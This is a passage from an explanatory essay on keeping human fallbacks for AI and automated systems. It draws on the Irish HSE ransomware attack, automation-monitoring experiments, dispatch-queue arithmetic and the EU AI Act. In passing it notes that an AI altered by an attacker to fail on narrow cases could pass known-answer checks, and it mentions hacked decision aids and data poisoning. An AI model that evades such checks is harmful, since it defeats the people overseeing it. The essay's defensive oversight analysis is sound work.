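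A label also can't show that the AI is drawing worse conclusions from good data. Operators can check for this by regularly running the AI on cases with known answers. A hospital might keep 100 scans with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. An AI that is right 95% of the time should get about 5 wrong, and one that has slipped to 85% should get about 15 wrong. But if it slipped because the hospital bought a new scanner, images from the old scanner won't reveal the problem, so the hospital has to keep adding recent cases. An AI that an attacker has altered to fail only on a narrow set of cases would probably pass this test too.

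Staff can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. Counting how often staff and the AI disagree can expose a badly degraded or broadly compromised system within about 20 cases, as the radiology example showed. If an unaided reading takes six minutes, reading 100 scans a day this way would take ten hours of a doctor's time. Reading one scan in ten would take an hour a day, but collecting 20 cases would then take two days.

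When the person and the AI disagree, something else has to settle the matter, preferably a source that uses neither the AI nor its data. A dispatcher can phone the ambulance, and a doctor can order a biopsy. Dakota Digital Academy's opinion essay *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues for keeping such sources in the armed forces by retiring older stand-alone equipment more slowly and training people to navigate, communicate and fight without networked computers. Its best point is that a hacked decision aid can mislead every unit that carries it, whereas a disloyal soldier does damage in one place.

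The essay concedes that this might cost more but does not estimate how much. The expense includes staff time as well as equipment, because somebody has to check the old instrument often enough to know what it normally shows.

### Ten minutes of doing the task by hand

Organisations usually schedule work without automation to preserve manual skill, but this practice may also make people better at noticing faults. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this with a flight simulation in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine readings. The automation sometimes failed, and participants were supposed to notice.

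In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, people did so only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. In the comparison groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

All the groups were poor at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. The two groups given ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more afterward. The NRC puts the improvement at about 66%. That is a relative gain from a low starting point, so many failures may still have gone undetected. For example, a rise from 30% to 50% would be a gain of about two thirds and would still leave half the failures undetected.

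The experiment ended with the third session, about 40 minutes later, so it can't show how long the gain would have lasted. The comparison groups had no equivalent interruption, so the benefit may have come from a break in the monotony rather than from handling the task. The participants were also not professionals. The NRC found no other direct test of whether returning a task to people helps them deal with failures, and it called the support "quite limited".

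A second experiment in the NRC's review had a similar result. Trainee operators ran a simulated chemical plant mostly by hand, mostly with high automation, or with a mixture of the two. Those who had the mixture understood the role of the automation best. Neither result shows how often a working crew would need such a session, but ten minutes is short enough for a crew to try one during a quiet shift and measure the effect.

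### Deciding who may stop using the system

A person who suspects a fault needs the authority to stop relying on the system before they can prove it. In the spring of 2021, Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, was very slow to reach this decision, then acted very quickly.

According to *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE's board commissioned from the consultancy PwC, an employee opened an infected spreadsheet on 18 March, and criminals spent the next eight weeks moving through the network. On 10 May, one hospital identified malicious activity. On 12 May, another hospital alerted the office of the HSE's chief information officer. The next day, the antivirus supplier emailed the HSE's security team about threats that nobody had dealt with. None of these warnings led the HSE to open an investigation. On 13 May, the Department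 of Health and the hospital that had raised the alert each blocked an attack on their own networks.

At about 1:00 a.m. on 14 May, the attackers launched Conti, ransomware that encrypts files so their owner can no longer read them. By 2:50, hospitals were reporting locked systems. The HSE then switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet, which shut the attackers out but also took down every system that was still working.

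The HSE had warning signals and was able to stop, but for four days nobody ordered a stop in response. A written rule can link signals to a stop by stating who on each shift may take the system out of use, what evidence is enough, and when a manager must review the decision. The rule should require little evidence where a short stop would do little harm. It doesn't help when the system is withdrawn, because someone outside the operation has already made that decision.

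The authority to stop a system is different from the authority to overrule it on a single case. Writing for the Modern War Institute, the management professor Michael Santoro argues that last-moment human overrides are least reliable in combat, where people have little time and no better information than the machine. His example is a white van that may belong to the enemy. If the cues that would help a soldier judge the van are systematic, he says, designers can build them into the system. If the situation is too novel for the system, he thinks a frightened soldier is unlikely to do better. He recommends that commanders decide in advance how to balance missed threats against wrongful attacks, and that operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

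The argument holds for a crew like the one that shot down the Tornado. It is weaker where the operator has information the system lacks, such as a phone call from a unit that has just driven past the van. Santoro's alternative also requires operators to watch a reliable machine for rare trouble, the kind of task Bainbridge thought people did badly. He suggests giving them technology to help, but it would be of little use unless it checked the system's performance independently.

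A machine can also return control to its operators automatically. The NRC describes a General Electric reactor control system that switches to manual operation when it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown. This gives operators a clear signal, but only for conditions the machine can detect. They also have to take over suddenly, as the pilots of flight 447 did when the autopilot disconnected.

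### Recovering the picture

When the HSE switched off its systems, health workers lost access to patient records, clinical systems and laboratory systems. They also lost email and the phones that ran over the network, which they would have used to ask each other for the missing information. Instead, they used mobile phones, analogue phone lines, fax machines and meetings in person.

A local copy of the essential facts would shorten this step. For an ambulance service, these are the open calls, the crews assigned to them and the last known position of each vehicle. A computer in the control room could save or print that list every 15 minutes without using the network. If 30 calls arrive each hour, the latest list would be missing at most seven or eight when the system fails. Two people can reconstruct those from memory and by radio, instead of the whole list.

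The copy needs a battery, paper and somebody to check that it is still being made. A printout of patients' details also needs protection. After a compromise, the latest copy may be as corrupt as the system it came from. The intruders were in the Irish network for eight weeks, so a copy of a whole server made during that time could have preserved their access. Older copies kept offline are safer but more out of date.

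Staff also need to know which systems to recover first. PwC found that the HSE had no prepared list of priority clinical systems, so the response teams could not focus on the most urgent ones at first. Such a list takes little more than a few meetings to prepare, and it is useful when a system is withdrawn as well as when one is attacked.

Working out what is happening takes people away from their work. The NRC notes that an unplanned switch from automatic to manual control creates a period of very high workload, and that crew members often have to change roles to cope. If nobody has assigned those roles beforehand, everyone may answer phones while no one keeps track of the ambulances, or the reverse.

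### Hospitals on paper

The HSE had 54 acute hospitals, about 4,000 locations and more than 70,000 devices. Many of its health workers went back to pen and paper. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that 31 of the acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy. By 14 June, a month after the attack, the HSE had restored only about half its applications. By 21 September, it had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications.

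Paper replaces a screen at the bedside fairly well, but it is much worse for moving information between people, especially as the number of patients rises. A laboratory system sends each result to the right ward at once. Without it, somebody has to carry the result over or read it over the phone while somebody else writes it down. If a phoned result takes three minutes of each person's time, 200 results a day take 20 staff hours. The same people also have to copy out medication lists and repeat questions that the electronic record would have answered. A hospital can therefore have enough forms and still be unable to treat its usual number of patients.

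Working without normal records also exposes staff to legal risk. On 21 May, the HSE gave doctors, nurses and midwives a clinical indemnity, which protects them against claims. They had already been working without those records for a week, so an indemnity is another document worth drafting in advance.

PwC credits staff with exceptional effort but does not estimate how many patients came to harm. The best measurement of such harm comes from *Hacked to Pieces?*, a 2023 working paper by Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota. They linked ransomware attacks on US hospitals to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer Medicare patients in the first week of an attack. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. The researchers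 estimated that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

It made sense to study patients who were already in hospital, because ambulances may take the sickest people elsewhere once an attack begins, which would distort a comparison of new patients. But the estimate is based on a small number of deaths and excludes most people under 65. It also measures the combined effect of losing records, laboratory links and communications. Losing only an AI system would probably do much less harm, unless the AI had become the only practical way to get through the caseload.

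### Two dispatchers and 30 calls an hour

The effect of caseload is easiest to see with a small, invented control room. Two dispatchers can handle 40 calls an hour with an AI system and 24 without it, and 30 calls arrive each hour. When the AI fails, the queue grows by 6 calls an hour, so a three-hour outage leaves

3 × (30 − 24) = 18

calls waiting. Once the AI is back, the dispatchers can handle 10 more calls an hour than arrive, and clearing the queue takes

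18 / (40 − 30) = 1.8 hours.

The disruption therefore lasts 4.8 hours, though the outage lasts only three. Someone who calls just as the AI returns still has 18 people ahead of them and waits 27 minutes.

The result depends heavily on how busy the room is. If 38 calls arrive each hour, the two dispatchers can keep up with the AI's help. But a three-hour outage leaves 42 calls waiting, and once the AI returns, the room can clear only 2 of them an hour on top of new calls, so the queue lasts another 21 hours. An employer that uses AI to run a control room with as few staff as possible saves money every day but loses the spare capacity it needs to recover quickly from an outage.

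A third dispatcher raises the number of calls the team can handle without the AI from 24 to 36 an hour, so no queue forms when 30 calls an hour come in. Keeping a third person on every shift would raise the wage bill by half, possibly to cover a few hours of outage a year. Having someone on call who can arrive within an hour is much cheaper. At most 6 calls are waiting by the time they arrive, and the three dispatchers clear them within another hour, while the AI is still off.

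A triage rule needs even fewer resources, but it mostly changes who waits. If a quarter of the calls can safely wait, 22.5 urgent calls arrive each hour, just within the dispatchers' capacity of 24. After three hours, 18 calls are still waiting, but none is urgent.

Sorting the calls also takes time. Without the AI, a dispatcher spends five minutes on each call. Spending another 30 seconds sorting each of the hour's 30 calls uses 15 of the two dispatchers' 120 minutes, so they can complete only 21 calls. After three hours, the queue is 27 calls instead of 18, and four or five of those callers have an urgent problem. The rule protects every urgent caller only if sorting takes 15 seconds or less. A short question that the dispatchers have rehearsed might meet that limit, but a form with ten boxes would not. If the service can pass the less urgent calls to another organisation instead of holding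 them, the queue also shrinks, provided that organisation doesn't use the same AI supplier.

According to the same figures, if a dispatcher wrongly distrusts the AI and switches it off for ten minutes while somebody checks it, the queue grows by one call. Because the delay is so small, the dispatcher should not need anyone's permission to switch it off.

Real calls arrive in bursts, so a queue would sometimes form even when the average rate looks safe. The example also assumes the dispatchers have kept their skill. If lack of practice has cut their unaided rate from 24 calls an hour to 20, three hours without the AI leaves 30 calls waiting instead of 18, and the queue takes three hours to clear.

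### Showing people how they use the AI

Taking the AI away for practice preserves skill but slows work. Another approach keeps the AI and tells people how much they are delegating to it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested such messages in *Designing Against Deskilling*. They call the messages metacognitive feedback because they aim to make people think about their own thinking.

The results cover 704 UK adults who practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. One group had no AI at any point. The other four practised with an assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers only on request. After each problem, two of those four groups saw a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for in the next problems. The message did not tell them how much help to request.

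| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with a points reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of answering a test question correctly by about half (1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). The two groups with feedback averaged about 66% on the six-question test and the two AI groups without it about 60%, a difference of about a third of a question.

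The evidence is weaker than the odds ratios suggest. Maier and colleagues preregistered one-sided tests, which count only an effect in the predicted direction, and the results were significant, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. The more usual two-sided tests would have put both just above the 0.05 threshold. The study also tested people straight after practice, so it can't show whether the benefit would last until an outage weeks later.

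Access to the assistant did no significant harm by itself, unlike in the chatbot experiments of Liu and colleagues. This may be because people had to request a full answer explicitly, which was perhaps enough to make them try the problem first. Only 39% of the people with AI alone ever requested one, whereas 61% of the AI group in Liu's second experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. Requiring an explicit request would be an easy change to make in software for professionals, but a poor one wherever they need the answer at once.

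The points reward gave people 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. People offered the reward used the assistant less, but they did not ask for significantly fewer full answers or do better on the test. The points had no cash value, so a stronger incentive might work. Employers therefore have a reason not to judge staff simply by how seldom they use the AI.

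Feedback of this kind could help a dispatcher or doctor notice that they have stopped doing part of the job themselves. But people who had just practised fractions with feedback did about as well as those who had practised without AI, and nobody has tested whether such feedback protects a skill that took years to learn.

### Returning safely

Staff are usually eager to switch the system back on, but switching back can itself cause errors. The NRC describes an experiment in which students played the video game Tetris with and without an aid that showed where the falling block would land. Both gaining and losing the aid disrupted their play. Tetris is very different from control-room work, but the result suggests restoring the system at a quiet moment and announcing the change. It also makes sense to wait until the system has been stable for a while, because if it fails again after returning,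 staff have to go through the change three times. In OpenAI's outage of 23 July, a second disruption followed the recovery.

The restored system has no record of what happened while it was off. In the control room, two dispatchers working by hand for three hours complete 72 calls. Typing these in at two minutes each takes 2.4 hours, just when they have 18 callers waiting. If they skip it, the AI may try to send an ambulance that is already carrying a patient. They can enter the calls that are still open first, which takes a few minutes, and leave the rest for a quieter time or for somebody else.

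Returning to a system takes longer after a compromise because staff have to establish that it is clean. Ireland's recovery depended in part on the attackers' decision to publish a decryption key on 20 May 2021. The HSE's contractor confirmed the next day that the key worked. The HSE issued a process for bringing systems back securely on 24 May, and most of the work took another three months. PwC thought that without the key, recovery would probably have taken considerably longer. The HSE would also probably have lost a significant amount of data, because it had copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

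Work done before anyone noticed the compromise also needs checking. If an AI has been giving corrupted advice on 100 cases a day for eight weeks, there are 5,600 cases to review. A log of what the AI recommended and what the person decided, with a copy kept outside the AI system, would let staff start with the serious cases in which the person followed the advice.

A withdrawn system may not come back. For a while after any replacement arrives, staff should record their own judgements before seeing its output, as they would with any new system.

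### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on oversight and backup for high-risk systems, which include AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching ambulances. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so neither Patriot nor Claude Gov would fall under it.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to do five things:

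- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires an organisation using a high-risk system to give the people overseeing it the necessary training and authority.

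Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must perform consistently over its lifetime and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. They must also guard against attacks such as the poisoning of training data.

These provisions cover the first two steps of a fallback well. Article 14 addresses noticing and stopping, and Article 15 addresses compromise. They cover the later steps only thinly. A backup is a permitted way to make a system robust, but it isn't required, and it concerns the technology. Neither article requires a control room to show that its staff can handle the calls after someone presses the stop button. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise governance frameworks that list what overseers must be able to do but give little attention to whether they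 realistically can.

An amending law has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to take effect in August 2026 for most uses and August 2027 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review. Emergency dispatch falls under the earlier date.

### When practice or manual work is the wrong fallback

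If the AI is much better than the people who use it, having them work without it also causes harm. The person in the opening example is right 90% of the time with the AI, 70% without it when out of practice, and 78% without it with regular practice. Handling a real case alone for practice lowers accuracy on that case by 12 percentage points (90 − 78), while the practice raises accuracy on each case during an outage by 8 points (78 − 70). If all cases matter equally, practice on real cases is therefore worthwhile only if outages affect at least one and a half times as many cases as the practice does. If one case in 20 is for practice, outages would have to affect at least 7.5% of all cases, and few services are down that much.

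This is a strong objection to switching off a good diagnostic system every other Friday, but a weaker one to practice in general, because staff can practise on old cases or in a simulator, as airline pilots do. They can also record their own judgement on a real case and then look at the AI's before acting. This takes more staff time, but the patient keeps most of the benefit of the AI. Practising on routine cases helps too, but it prepares people less well for hard ones.

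Drills also use money that could be spent elsewhere. An hour's exercise for 100 employees takes up 100 working hours, and if they know the date and scenario in advance, they may learn little about a real failure. If the caseload is far more than people could handle, most of the work would go undone even if their manual skills were perfect. An organisation in that position should spend first on a second system that shares as little as possible with the main one, and on deciding which cases people will take.

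In some operations, the best fallback is to stop. A factory can shut down a production line, and a bank can hold loan applications until the next day. Staff then need to know when and how to stop, which is far easier to teach and test than running the process by hand.

Whether a stop is safe depends on who has to wait. When a hospital cancels radiotherapy, the patient's tumour keeps growing. A driverless car that halts is safe in a car park but not in the fast lane of a motorway. For work like this, planners have to limit how long the stop can last and have people ready to take over before time runs out. The stop must also work without the failed system, as when a spring closes a valve after the power goes off. A shutdown command that has to travel through the AI's own network doesn't meet that requirement.
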